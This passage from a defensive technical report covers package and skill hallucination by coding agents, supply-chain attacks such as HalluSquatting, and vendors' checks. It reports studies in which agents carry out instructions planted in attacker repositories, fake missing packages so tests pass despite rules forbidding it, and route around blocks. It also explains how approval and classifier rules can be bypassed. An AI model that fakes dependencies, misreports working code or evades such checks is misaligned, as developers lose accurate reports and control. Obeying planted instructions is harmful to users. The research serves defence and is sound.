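Network rules usually list addresses, not packages. If a rule lets an agent reach PyPI, the agent can download any package on it, including a slopsquatting one, because they all come from the same servers. The package's name is inside an encrypted request, which these rules don't inspect.

Halden can solve this by letting the sandbox contact only its proxy registry. The sandbox then cannot reach the public registries directly, and the proxy allows or blocks each package. The proxy should offer downloads only, because any permitted address that accepts uploads could be used to send data out.

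A sandbox limits the damage if a bad package gets through. Park recommends installing packages in a temporary container or virtual machine, limiting outgoing connections to approved addresses, and resetting the environment after each run. Malware in such a sandbox can't read passwords stored elsewhere on the computer or send what it finds to an unapproved server, and the reset removes anything it leaves behind. The connection limit would also have stopped PhantomRaven's packages from fetching their malicious code. The test packages in the llms.txt study could still have been installed, but they couldn't have contacted the researchers.

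The sandbox doesn't protect whatever is inside it, which usually includes the project's source code and any access keys the agent needs. The makers of NanoClaw, a personal assistant that runs in a container, told Spira and colleagues that their design assumes anyone who gains control of an agent can take all the data it can reach. The container is there to protect other agents and the host computer. An agent should therefore get as few keys as possible, each with narrow permissions.

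A sandbox also doesn't make the agent's work safe to use elsewhere. If the agent adds a malicious package to a project and the change is merged, the package will later run on computers without the sandbox's limits.

### What package checks leave out

Agents also install things that don't come from a package registry. A package manager can fetch a package directly from a code repository, and an agent can download a container image (a program bundled with the system files it needs), a code editor extension, or a skill. Attackers already use some of these routes. According to the Google Threat Intelligence Group, attackers known as TeamPCP compromised software on Docker Hub, a registry of container images, as well as on PyPI and npm between February and May 2026.

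The table shows what each check can normally cover. It omits sandboxes because a sandbox restricts every install in the same way, without checking any of them.

| What the agent fetches | Hook | Wrapper | Proxy registry | Check before merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct package | Yes, if the command names it | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Transitive package | No | Yes | Yes | Yes, with a lock file |
| Package from another package manager | Only with a rule for that command | Only if supported | Only if it serves that registry | Only if it reads that manager's files |
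| Package from a repository address | Only with a rule for addresses | Varies | Usually not | Yes, if the project records the address |
| Container image | Only with a separate rule | No | Only if it handles images | Only if a project file names the image |
| Editor extension | Only with a separate rule | No | Only if it handles extensions | Rarely |
| Agent skill | Only with a separate rule | No | Only if it handles skills | Only if the skill is in the project |

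The "no" entries for wrappers are based on the three tools above, whose documentation lists only package managers. Some proxies cover more, such as Socket's, which includes Open VSX (a registry of editor extensions) and registries for .NET, Go and Conda.

A practical rule is to refuse any install the checks can't identify. If Halden's agents need only npm and PyPI packages, its network can block all other sources until somebody has a reason to add one and a way to check it.

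### Repositories under the wrong owner

A GitHub repository's address contains an owner and a project name, but people tend to remember only the project name. For example, librepods, a project for using AirPods with other companies' devices, is owned by kavishdevar, which the project's name doesn't indicate. An agent told to "clone librepods" has to find the owner or make one up.

Spira and colleagues describe an attack that exploits this, which they call HalluSquatting. The attacker registers an owner name that models tend to invent and publishes a repository under it containing malicious instructions for agents. The team asked six models, without web search, for commands to clone 15 repositories, repeating the request for each repository 100 times per model.

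For ten popular repositories created in 2025, the models gave the wrong owner in an average of 92.4% of answers, compared with 0.9% for five created between 2013 and 2018. In 53 of the 60 combinations of model and recent repository, all 100 answers were wrong.

The team attributes the gap to training data, since the models could have seen the old repositories but not most of the recent ones. That is probably right, but the old repositories are also famous, each with more than 180,000 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). The rate for an obscure repository from 2015 might be much worse than 0.9%.

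An attacker could have registered the owner name in 27% of the answers for recent repositories. Many wrong answers named an account that already belonged to somebody else, so the 92.4% does not mean that an attacker could capture nearly every request.

The team then tested the whole attack on six coding assistants, using librepods and a harmless stand-in for malware. The assistant fetched the planted repository and carried out its instructions in 20% to 65% of 20 trials, depending on the assistant and the type of payload. Package checks don't cover the cloning step, because `git clone` doesn't contact a package registry.

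The companies gave these replies:

| Recipient | Reply |
|---|---|
| Google | Filed a bug and will decide whether it needs a fix |
| Cline, a coding assistant | Will consider warnings or guardrails |
| ClawHub, a registry of agent skills | Agreed that there is a risk, pointed to its malware checks, and is considering reserved names and stricter installation steps |
| GitHub | Not a security risk in GitHub, because the cause is how models and agents behave |
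| Cursor | Not eligible for a reward, because the rules exclude asking an AI to run untrusted instructions |
| OpenAI | Outside the reward program unless there is a further, verifiable security impact |
| Anthropic | Outside the program, and the tested applications belong to other companies. A second address for model problems had not replied |
| xAI | Outside the program. Its safety team later acknowledged the report |
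| OpenClaw, a personal assistant | Out of scope, because a trusted user chose to install the skill |
| NanoClaw | Not a vulnerability, because the damage stays in the container |

Many of these replies apply the rules of bug-bounty programs, which pay for flaws in a company's own product, so a company that rejects a report may still see a danger. But GitHub assigns responsibility to the agents, and Anthropic assigns it to other companies' applications, so a team using these tools can't assume that anyone has fixed the problem.

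Spira and colleagues suggest changing the agent's download function so that it always searches before fetching. This would make the search mandatory instead of advisory, though in their tests the agent still chose the wrong repository in 6.6% of the runs with a search. They also suggest that GitHub could forbid two owners from using the same repository name. This would disrupt ordinary work, because developers routinely copy a project to their own account under its original name. A simpler option would be a hook that prompts the user for the full address when they give only a project name.

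### Skills that don't exist

Models also invent names for agent skills. In *Skills That Don't Exist*, Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2026) sent 15,000 prompts to 12 configurations, made up of four standalone models and eight agents. They took 5,000 prompts from forum questions and based the other 10,000 on descriptions of real skills. They counted a name as invented only if they couldn't find it in the skill registries or on GitHub.

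The share of invented names ranged from 6.5% for GPT-5.4-mini to 62.0% for the OpenCode agent running Ministral-3 8B, a small open model. The paper describes these rates as higher than those Spracklen and colleagues found for packages, but the measures differ. Yuan and colleagues count each distinct name once per configuration, so a real skill that a model recommends 100 times counts the same as an invented one it mentions once. Counting every mention could give a much lower rate.

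A high rate of invented names can also come from very few answers. Claude Code recommended no skill for 90.9% of the prompts and produced only 234 distinct names, of which 81 (34.6%) were invented.

The team ran 500 prompts ten times each on seven configurations to measure how often the same invented names recur. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented a name, the most frequent one for that prompt appeared in an average of 7.8 of the ten runs. Its 25 most common invented names made up 63% of its invented recommendations, and the top 50 made up 96%. Across all seven configurations, the top 500 names made up 57%. These figures come from repeating the same prompts, so an attacker who registered those names would probably catch a smaller share of the invented recommendations on new prompts.

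Different configurations mostly invent different names. Of the 5,669 invented names in the main test, only 410 (7.2%) came from more than one configuration. The paper reports that these shared names account for 15.3% of 6,212 "hallucination events" and concludes that models recommend them especially often. But the numbers fit counting each name once per configuration, which would count a shared name at least twice however often models recommend it. The total is also hard to reconcile with the paper's separate counts for the 12 configurations, which add up to 18,338.

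Existing checks work poorly on invented skill names. A web search for "file-system-operations" finds many relevant pages, but they don't show that a skill with that name exists. Only 9.3% of the invented names were close enough to a real skill's name for an ordinary typosquatting filter to catch. A package lookup can give false reassurance, because 851 of the names (15%) belong to real packages on PyPI or npm.

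Yuan and colleagues recommend looking up the skill's exact name in a trusted index and refusing any name that doesn't lead to an actual skill file. In a related test, they gave four open models ten real skill names with each prompt, which cut the average rate of invented names from 40.8% to 3.2%. Even then, no model recommended the correct skill more than 16% of the time.

An invented skill name passes an existence check once an attacker registers it, just as an invented package name does. Scanning a skill is harder than scanning a package because the harmful part may be an ordinary sentence of instructions to the agent. Until scanners can judge such instructions reliably, a short allow-list of skills that somebody has read is safer.

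## What happens after a refusal, and what false alarms cost

When a check refuses a package, the coding task is still unfinished, and what happens next can undo the benefit of the check. An agent may fake the missing package to get its tests to pass, and a developer who sees too many warnings may start approving all of them.

### Six ways to respond

| Response | With a developer present | Unattended agent | Main risk |
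|---|---|---|---|
| Block | For missing names and known malware | The same, with a reason the agent can read | The agent looks for a way around the block |
| Warn and continue | For weak evidence | Only as a record for later review | The code runs before anyone reads the warning |
| Regenerate | Before showing the answer | For missing names, with a limit on attempts | The model invents another name |
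| Substitute a known package | As a suggestion | Only from an approved list | The substitute does something else |
| Write the function without the package | For short, simple functions | The same, if the agent reports it | A fake stand-in, or home-made security code |
| Ask a person | For a few unusual cases | Hold the install until someone answers | People approve out of habit |

The right response to a refusal depends mainly on the evidence behind it. A tool can regenerate automatically when a package name doesn't exist, because a mistake usually leads to only one more attempt. Thin metadata is a reason to ask someone, which is why Hillah and colleagues set a lower threshold for review than for blocking.

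Substituting a package requires knowing what the task needs, and the package with the most similar name may be unrelated. Models sometimes substitute well without being told to. Raj and Sahu gave Llama 3.1 8B ten prompts that asked for made-up packages by name, and in six cases it used real ones instead, such as pdfplumber. In another, it replaced the invented hyperfaiss with faiss, which their classifier also flagged.

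### Retrying with the same model and with a larger one

Each model's second attempt in Raj and Sahu's agent uses a higher temperature, a setting that makes the model's choice of words more random.

| Stage | Prompts | Ended without a flagged name |
|---|---|---|
| First answer from Llama 3.1 8B | 300 | 186 (62%) |
| Second answer from the same model | 114 | 28 (24.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B, up to two answers | 85 | 14 (16.5%) |
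| All stages together | 300 | 228 (76%) |

A rate limit kept one of the 86 remaining prompts from reaching the larger model. Including that one, 72 prompts were unsuccessful and would end with a warning not to install the package.

Retrying repaired few prompts relative to the number of extra answers it required. If every failed run used both attempts, the agent generated between 570 and 584 answers for 300 prompts, nearly twice as many as without retries. The small model generated about four extra answers for each prompt it repaired, and the large one generated 11 or 12.

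The 76% figure doesn't predict everyday performance, because 105 of the prompts were meant to make the model invent something. The small model never used up its attempts on the data engineering prompts, but it did on 73.3% of the prompts in the hardest group. An answer without a flagged name may still contain code that doesn't work.

### Why a similar model makes the same mistakes

The larger model failed on 71 of its 85 prompts (83.5%). Raj and Sahu attribute this to the two models' shared training data and methods. If both learned from tutorials that call a package by an informal name, both may suggest that name, and asking the second model whether the package exists only draws on similar training. Invented names such as vectorcache and embedflow appeared in both models' answers.

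But some of the 71 failures were probably false alarms, because the classifier also flags correct lines such as `import PIL`. Regenerating can't fix these, since any competent model may write the same line again. The paper doesn't report how often the second model repeated the exact name that the first had invented.

Other research supports the general explanation. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models with the same developer or base architecture are more likely to make the same mistakes. Using another company's model may not help much if both models are highly capable. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured the correlation between models' errors when they judge answers, where 0 means no correlation and 1 means perfect correlation. It was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models, but only 0.07 between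 leading models and open-weight ones. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

None of these three studies tested package names, for which the evidence is less clear. Churilov measured the overlap between two models as the share of all the distinct names either one invented that both invented. The overlap was only 17.6% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which come from the same company, and 34.2% for DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, which come from different companies. Raj and Sahu recommend pairing Llama with a model from another family, but haven't tested such a pairing.

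A retry should also change something. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (2026) notes that a model at temperature zero gives the same reply to the same input, and recommends telling the model what was wrong, limiting the number of attempts, and stopping if an error repeats. But in *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters did worse after seeing their own failed program than when simply asked again. The difference disappeared at 7 billion. A reasonable compromise for a small local model would be to repeat the request with a short list of package names to avoid, although that study didn't test this.

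### What agents do when they can't install a package

In *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents*, Matter (2026) built small Python projects for an AI agent to set up so that their tests would run. The projects needed a package the agent couldn't obtain, for example because it was on a company server the agent couldn't reach. Matter first used SetupX, an existing agent for this job, with the model Qwen3.5 Plus. In all 16 runs, the agent faked the missing package and the tests passed. With a rule against this in the prompt, it still faked the package in 15 of 24 runs. One agent mentioned the rule and then described its fake package as "the expected environment setup, not a test workaround".

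Matter then built a simpler agent to compare remedies. The table shows how many of 16 runs ended with a fake.

| What the agent had | Qwen3.5-Plus | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|
| No rule and no reporting tool | 16 | 16 |
| A tool for reporting problems | 16 | 16 |
| A direct rule in the prompt | 3 | 0 |
| The rule, the tool, and an automatic stop after a report | 0 | 0 |

With only the rule, Qwen's other 13 runs continued to the 60-step limit. The reporting tool and automatic stop gave it a way to finish, and 15 of its 16 runs then ended by reporting failure. These measures didn't stop either model from setting up a project whose dependencies were available. They also worked in SetupX once the agent could report through a proper tool call. In another agent, Repo2Run, they worked only after Matter replaced a prompt that put more emphasis on passing tests. The experiments covered only two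 impossible projects, so the exact rates may not hold elsewhere.

If an agent writes a fake package to stand in for a missing one, the fake contains no attacker's code, but it hides that the program doesn't work. It also leaves the missing package's name in the project, which becomes dangerous if an attacker registers that name. When an agent writes a function itself, it should therefore give the code a different name and tell the developer, instead of imitating the missing package.

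Whether an agent reports a problem depends heavily on the model. In *The Working Set of a Coding Agent* (2026), researchers deleted a fact that the task required. In 17 of 46 trials the agent reported that it was blocked, in 26 it carried on without the fact, and in three it recreated the missing file. Claude Opus reported the problem in all eight of its trials, and GPT-5 in none of its eight.

Refusals also make agents use more time and tokens on the tasks they complete. In *Permission Denied*, Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026) tested 12 coding agents that could reach only a limited list of network addresses, had mostly read-only files and had no administrator rights. On tasks that were still solvable, the success rate fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. Successful runs took 13% more time and 26% more tokens than the same agent's successful unrestricted runs on the same task. The agents rarely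 gave up early, and runs that hit a network block averaged about ten blocked requests.

These restrictions go well beyond a package check, so refusing one package probably costs less. The agents also received only ordinary system errors, with no explanation. In two tasks the team studied closely, nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building tools from source code or finding other data. Similarly, an agent that can't get a package from one source may fetch it from another that nobody checks.

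A refusal should name the package, give the reason and list the permitted next steps, including stopping. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a similar design for an automatic reviewer that decides whether Claude Code may carry out an action. Claude Code receives the reason for each refusal and an instruction not to work around it. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code asks a person, or ends the run if nobody is there to ask.

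### How carefully people read approval prompts

Asking a person helps only if that person looks at the question. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands they approve are probably safe, so the figure alone doesn't show that they are careless.

Anthropic's experiment is better evidence. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic used these results to promote its automatic reviewer, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic doesn't say whether any of the commands installed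 a package.

Some people stop reading prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files. Weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script will do. Likewise, `pip install` followed by a name doesn't show whether somebody registered the package only two days ago.

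*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep working rather than growing trust, so a tool shouldn't treat a long record of approvals as evidence that a developer trusts new packages. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users both turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent more often. Interrupting is less useful against a malicious install script, which can finish before anyone reacts.

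Prompts can be more informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most approval prompts in current products show only the raw command, while some designs explain the risk or ask for approval of a whole plan. For a package, the prompt could show its registration date and where the agent found the name. An agent could also list all new packages in its plan, so that the developer makes a single decision. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely, although many of these rejections may be unrelated to security.

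### How many alarms are correct

As with malware scanners, most of a scorer's alarms can be false simply because malicious packages are rare. The following example uses some measured numbers and some assumed ones.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Package names proposed | 10,000 | Chosen for the example |
| Invented names | 400 (4%) | Churilov measured 3.6% to 5.0% |
| Invented names that attackers have registered | 4 (1% of 400) | Assumed. Churilov found that about 1% had been registered by anyone |
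| Malicious packages the scorer catches | 80% | Assumed |
| Real packages the scorer wrongly flags | 2% | Assumed |

An existence check stops 396 of the 400 invented names. The four dangerous names pass the check along with the 9,600 real packages, and the scorer examines all 9,604. It correctly flags 3.2 packages on average and wrongly flags 192, so the share of correct alarms is

3.2 / (3.2 + 192) = 1.6%

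That is about one correct alarm in 61. The next table changes only the false-alarm rate.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms | Correct alarms | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 960 | 3.2 | 0.3% |
| 2% | 192 | 3.2 | 1.6% |
| 0.4% | 38 | 3.2 | 7.7% |
| 0.1% | 10 | 3.2 | 25% |
| 0.01% | 1 | 3.2 | 77% |

Improving the catch rate has much less effect. If a scorer caught all four malicious packages but kept the 2% false-alarm rate, still only 2% of its alarms would be correct. If attackers registered ten times as many invented names, that share would rise to 14%, the same as if the false-alarm rate fell to 0.2%. A tool maker can't control how many names attackers register, so lowering the false-alarm rate is the most important improvement to make.

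The assumption of four malicious packages may be too high. Churilov knew of malware under only one of the 2,282 invented names, though he hadn't inspected most of the registered packages. If that were the true rate, the scorer would raise nearly 1,400 false alarms for each malicious package it caught.

Spending two minutes on each of the 195 alarms would take a person about six and a half hours. That may be worthwhile to stop three malicious packages, but only if the person examines each alarm properly. If reviewers were no more attentive than Anthropic's testers and rejected 13.6% of the dangerous packages, they would stop fewer than one of the four on average. They might do better with a specific warning than with an ordinary permission prompt.

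Saving decisions would reduce the work, because the 10,000 proposals include many repeats of popular packages and nobody needs to review the same version twice. One correct decision about pil would have settled all 36 of Raj and Sahu's flags for it.

### The combined cost of several checks

False alarms add up when a tool checks a whole dependency tree. For an average npm package and its dependencies, one install can mean 80 checks. If each has a 2% chance of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is

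1 − 0.98<sup>80</sup> ≈ 80%

False alarms would then stop four out of five installs of harmless packages. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per package, they would stop about 8%.

Adding a second check can make this better or worse. A tool that refuses a package when either of two checks flags it catches more malware but raises more false alarms. Requiring both to agree, as in the example with GuardDog and IntelGuard, reduces false alarms but misses more malware. Anthropic measured this trade-off with its automatic reviewer, which judges all kinds of actions. A quick first stage wrongly flagged about 850 of 10,000 ordinary actions (8.5%). A slower second stage reconsidered only the flagged actions and cut the false alarms to about 40 (0.4%). But the share of dangerous actions that got through rose from 6.6% to 17%, in a sample of 52.

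This arrangement also saves computing time, because the slower check runs on only a small share of actions. For packages, a registry lookup takes one request, a GuardDog scan takes a few seconds, and a sandbox run takes several times as long. A tool can look up every name, scan new versions, and use the sandbox only for the few packages that still look suspicious. Most packages are then delayed only briefly. False alarms are a bigger problem than this delay, because they interrupt a developer or send an agent looking for another route.

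## Which checks coding tools ship and which are on by default

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent and Replit's agent both check packages by default. Copilot compares new dependencies with a database of known malware and security flaws, and Replit blocks packages that Socket has flagged. OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code rely mostly on general controls, such as network limits and command approval, which also cover installs. The makers' security documentation doesn't describe any of these tools routinely looking up proposed package names in a registry.

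### The defaults compared

In the table, "not documented" means the maker's security documentation describes no such check, though one may still exist. "Not checked" means the comparison doesn't cover the tool.

| Tool | Registry lookup | Advisory or malware check | Network limits and approval | What an administrator can impose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Not documented | On by default | Firewall on by default, but open to public registries | A list of network addresses |
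| Copilot in the editor VS Code | Not documented | Optional, in preview | Approval levels, and an optional sandbox | Limits on tools, permissions and network access |
| Codex | Not documented | Not documented | No network access by default | Network addresses and command rules |
| Claude Code | Not documented | Not documented | An automatic reviewer or approval prompts | Command rules and a sandbox |
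| Replit | Not documented | On by default, supplied by Socket | Blocks flagged packages | No setting for the package check |
| Cursor, Google's coding agents, Amazon's Kiro | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked | Not checked |

None of the documented settings is a list of approved packages. The closest substitute is to let the agent reach only a company's own curated registry, which Copilot cloud agent and Codex both support through their lists of allowed addresses.

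### Copilot checks the finished change

Copilot cloud agent works on a task inside GitHub and proposes the result as a pull request. GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* (2025) announced the agent's dependency check in October 2025. When the agent adds a dependency, GitHub looks for it in the GitHub Advisory Database. GitHub says the check covers malware advisories and any flaw rated High or Critical on CVSS, a standard severity scale. If the check finds a match, the agent tries to fix the problem before completing the pull request. The session log records the check's findings and the agent's response, and a person must still review and merge the change.

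The check is free and on by default, though repository administrators have been able to turn off individual validation tools since March 2026 (GitHub, *Configure Copilot coding agent's validation tools*, 2026). In June, GitHub extended the same checks to other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex, when they work within a GitHub repository (GitHub, *Security validation for third-party coding agents*, 2026). The check doesn't run when a developer uses Codex on a laptop.

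However, Copilot may have to install a new package to run the project's tests, so a malicious install script could run in the agent's environment before the check finds the advisory.

The agent's firewall doesn't prevent this, because it allows access to the package registries of popular programming languages by default. GitHub says this access is meant to let the agent download dependencies. The firewall may stop malware from sending stolen data to an unknown server, but GitHub warns that sophisticated attacks may get around it. It also doesn't cover the setup steps that a team configures, or MCP servers, which are programs that give an agent extra tools.

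An organization can make the firewall stricter. GitHub's *Organization firewall settings for Copilot cloud agent* (2026) describes settings, added in April, that let administrators switch off the default list for all repositories, add an internal registry, and prevent addresses from being added at the repository level. Using all three would force every download the firewall covers through the company's registry. By default, these choices are made separately for each repository.

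### Replit checks before the download

Replit hosts both the agent and the environment in which its code runs, so it can put a check between the package manager and the registry without asking the user to install anything. It announced this check, Package Firewall, in June 2026. Replit (2026) says the firewall is on for every user, has no setting to configure, and covers npm, Yarn, pnpm, pip and Go modules.

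When a user or the agent runs an install command, the firewall looks the package up in Socket's data. If Socket has flagged it, the firewall blocks the download and gives the reason. The agent receives the same message, so it can correct a misspelled name, propose another package or ask the user. The firewall also blocks some versions with known vulnerabilities, as in Replit's own example of a blocked form-data installation.

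The two designs give different results for the same package.

| Package the agent proposes | Copilot cloud agent | Replit |
|---|---|---|
| Malware that both databases list | Flags it in the change, possibly after it has run | Blocks it before the download |
| Version with a known High or Critical flaw | Flags it, and the agent tries to fix it | Blocks it if Socket's data or Replit's policy covers it |
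| Version with a known Medium flaw | Doesn't flag it | Depends on the policy |
| Slopsquatting package that nobody has flagged | Lets it through | Lets it through |
| Name that nobody has registered | No advisory to find, and the install fails | Nothing to block, and the install fails |

Replit lists slopsquatting among the threats its firewall catches, but the firewall catches only packages that Socket has already flagged. Socket scans packages itself, so it may flag one before a public advisory appears. Replit gives no figures on how quickly Socket flags packages or how many slopsquatting packages the firewall has stopped.

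Replit's check runs early enough to protect the environment where the agent works. Copilot's check examines the proposed change itself, so it can still flag a dependency that the agent added to a project file but did not install. Replit partly covers that case with separate scans that look for newly disclosed flaws in installed dependencies and audit the whole project before publication.

### Optional checks for Copilot in an editor

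Many developers use Copilot in VS Code on their own computer, where the cloud agent's firewall doesn't apply. GitHub (2026) offers a separate dependency scan through its MCP server. The scan has been in public preview since May 2026 for repositories with Dependabot alerts turned on. The agent sends the dependencies to the Advisory Database and gets back the affected packages and the severity of each flaw.

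A developer has to enable this scan and then ask the agent to run it, so it can be skipped, like any lookup tool that a model may or may not use. Partners supply similar tools. For example, Endor Labs has an agent that checks dependencies when someone mentions the agent in a pull request comment.

The editor's other protections are general. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* describes approval levels and a sandbox, but the sandbox allows outgoing network connections by default, so an agent inside it can still download any public package unless someone restricts its network access.

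### Codex closes the network

Codex has no documented check for packages, but its default settings make it difficult to install one without the developer noticing. On a developer's computer, its sandbox has no network access, and Codex must ask before it runs a command that needs the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. A command such as `pip install flask-auth` would normally trigger that request, and the developer would then have to judge the package name.

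Codex appeared in the records of the llms.txt study, so it had network access on at least some machines. Presumably someone had approved the command or changed the default.

The cloud version of Codex first runs a setup script that installs the project's dependencies with full internet access. The agent then starts work, offline by default. The setup script can use any secrets the team has configured, such as access keys, but Codex removes them before the agent starts.

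This protects the secrets from a package that the agent installs during its task, but not from a malicious package already on the project's dependency list. Suppose an agent adds a slopsquatting package to that list and a colleague merges the change. The setup script for a later task then installs the package, and the package's install script runs with full internet access while the secrets are present. The offline phase starts only after that, so a team that uses this arrangement also needs a check before merging or a proxy registry for the setup script.

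Teams can also allow internet access during the agent phase. OpenAI's *Agent internet access* describes a "Common dependencies" preset that allows PyPI, npm, GitHub and dozens of other sites. Another option limits the agent to requests that read data. This makes it harder to send data out, but a package download is a read request, so the agent can still install anything those sites offer.

Administrators can limit Codex's network access to certain addresses and set rules for commands that start with particular text. According to OpenAI, a rule can allow a command, require approval or forbid it. If several rules match, Codex applies the strictest. On business plans, OpenAI can deliver an administrator's rules to the command-line tool, the app and the editor extension together. A company could therefore require approval for every command that starts with `pip install`, whatever an individual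 developer prefers.

### Claude Code judges who chose the package

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before running any shell command that isn't read-only. In auto mode, a second model, called a classifier, decides instead. Anthropic says auto mode became the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max and Team plans on August 14, 2026. Enterprise customers had to turn it on themselves at that point.

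The classifier is a general control, but its instructions have included a rule about packages. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Willison, 2026) published the default rules from March 2026. One rule allowed Claude to install dependencies the project already declared, as long as Claude had not changed the dependency list in the same session. It explicitly excluded package names that Claude chose itself, and the stated reason was typosquatting and supply-chain attacks.

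| Command | Under the March 2026 rules |
|---|---|
| `npm install`, with the project's original dependency list | Allowed |
| `npm install`, after Claude added a package to the list | Outside the exception |
| `npm install example-charts`, with a name that Claude chose | Outside the exception |

The second row closes a loophole in which an agent writes a new package name into package.json and then runs a command that looks routine. When a command is "outside the exception", the classifier has to judge it, and Claude Code may still run it. Anthropic updates these rules between releases, so the current wording may differ.

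The classifier bases that judgement on the user's messages and the commands that Claude runs, but not the output of those commands, according to Anthropic. If Claude queried npm and found that a package was two days old, the classifier wouldn't have that information. If a user asks for the exact action that Claude is about to take, the classifier allows it unless an unconditional rule forbids it. A developer who pastes in a package name invented by another chatbot and asks Claude to install it could therefore override the caution about unfamiliar names.

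Willison doesn't trust a protection that relies on a model, because the same input may not always produce the same decision. He would prefer a sandbox that restricts files and network connections by fixed rules. He also notes that a rule allowing declared dependencies wouldn't stop an attack like the one that day on LiteLLM, a Python library for calling language models. If a project doesn't fix the version, `pip install -r requirements.txt` can fetch a malicious new release.

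An administrator can make Claude Code stricter in several ways, such as naming the company's internal package registry in the classifier's settings so that it blocks installs from public registries. No registry is set by default, and the classifier reads the entry as ordinary prose, so blocking an install still depends on the model's judgement.

Anthropic recommends a "deny" rule in centrally managed settings for anything that must never run, because Claude Code applies it before the classifier and users can't override it. But such a rule matches the command as written. In Anthropic's example, a rule for `git push` misses `git -C <dir> push`. A rule against `pip install` might likewise miss `python -m pip install`.

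A sandbox works regardless of how a command is worded. Anthropic lets administrators require one for all developers. But if the sandbox can't start, Claude Code by default shows a warning and runs commands without it. A company that relies on the sandbox should turn on the setting that makes a failed start an error.

### What is known about use

Documented defaults don't show how people run these tools. Anthropic reports that, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that automatically approves some shell commands. Most of these rules were broad enough to let almost any code run. A quarter of interactive sessions started with all permission prompts bypassed. These figures predate the August change of default, and auto mode now ignores the broadest rules.

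Some companies set the mode centrally. Garner Health, for example, made auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees. At Gusto, a payroll company, the classifier refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions, but Anthropic doesn't report how many of those refusals concerned packages. OpenAI lets its own staff's Codex connect to expected sites, blocks some others and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

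The totals published by the two makers with package checks are hard to interpret. GitHub says it prevented "hundreds of potential security leaks and vulnerabilities" between October 2025 and June 2026. That total also covers leaked passwords and flaws in the agent's own code, so the number of bad dependencies is unknown. Replit's firewall has blocked about 8,000 packages a day, according to Plushcap's summary of a post by the company. The summary doesn't separate malware from old versions with known flaws, or repeated attempts to install the same package from attempts to install different ones. Neither company reports how often its checks raise false alarms.

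Augment Code, a smaller company, claims that its coding assistant runs checks the other companies don't document. *Slopsquatting: Stop AI-Generated Package Traps* (Shah, 2025), which the company published, says the assistant compares package names with live registries, validates signatures and examines publication histories before a developer sees the suggestion. The article is marketing material with no test results, and it criticizes its competitors Copilot and Cursor without evidence.

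The same page includes a short script for checking a Python project's dependencies. It prints "not found" for any HTTP status other than 200, so a server error would look like an invented package. The script isn't part of Augment Code's product, but it's a reason to ask for more detail about how the product handles failed lookups.

### Trend Micro's comparison of coding agents

Park's 2025 study for Trend Micro is the best-known attempt to compare whole coding tools by how many package names they invent. Park had a model write 100 Python web development tasks, each of which had to combine several libraries released in the past 12 months. Eleven models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic answered all 100. Park then took the ten tasks with the worst results and ran them by hand in Claude Code, Codex and Cursor, adding three MCP servers to Cursor.

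He reports that the coding agents invented roughly half as many package names as the models alone, and that Cursor invented the fewest. On difficult tasks, the models typically invented two to four names and the agents one or two. The paper shows the individual counts as a coloured grid and gives no overall rates.

It also prints five examples in full, which reveal a problem with the tasks.

| Agent | Names missing from PyPI | Did the prompt ask for them? |
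|---|---|---|
| Cursor | graphitorm, morpher | Yes, both |
| Cursor | serverless, serverless-python-requirements | Only for a "Serverless Framework plugin" |
| Claude Code | opentelemetry-instrumentation-litestar | No |
| Claude Code | pywebsocketx, vulcanmind | Yes, both |
| Codex | nebula-framework, stardb, authfusion, wavesocket | Yes, all four |

Eight of the 11 missing names came from the prompt. The model that wrote the tasks had evidently invented some libraries, and the agents used them as instructed. An agent should still notice that a requested package doesn't exist, but failing to notice is different from inventing the name. The Codex example has four missing names, more than the one or two Park describes as typical for agents.

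The improvement over the models may come partly from how Park chose the tasks. He picked those on which the models had done worst, and some of those bad results were probably chance, so even the same models would likely invent fewer names on a second attempt. Some of the models' errors may also not have been errors. For example, the study counts opentelemetry as an invented package, although it is the correct import name for opentelemetry-api.

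The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of live validation. Park didn't run Cursor without the extra servers, and Cursor could choose among several models, so its lower count might come from the model, the search tool or the other additions. The tasks date from May 2025, and the newest Claude model in the study was Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All the products have changed since. The study is reasonable evidence that agents with search tools could still propose packages that didn't exist in 2025, but it doesn't show which tool is safest now.

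### Newer tests measure something else

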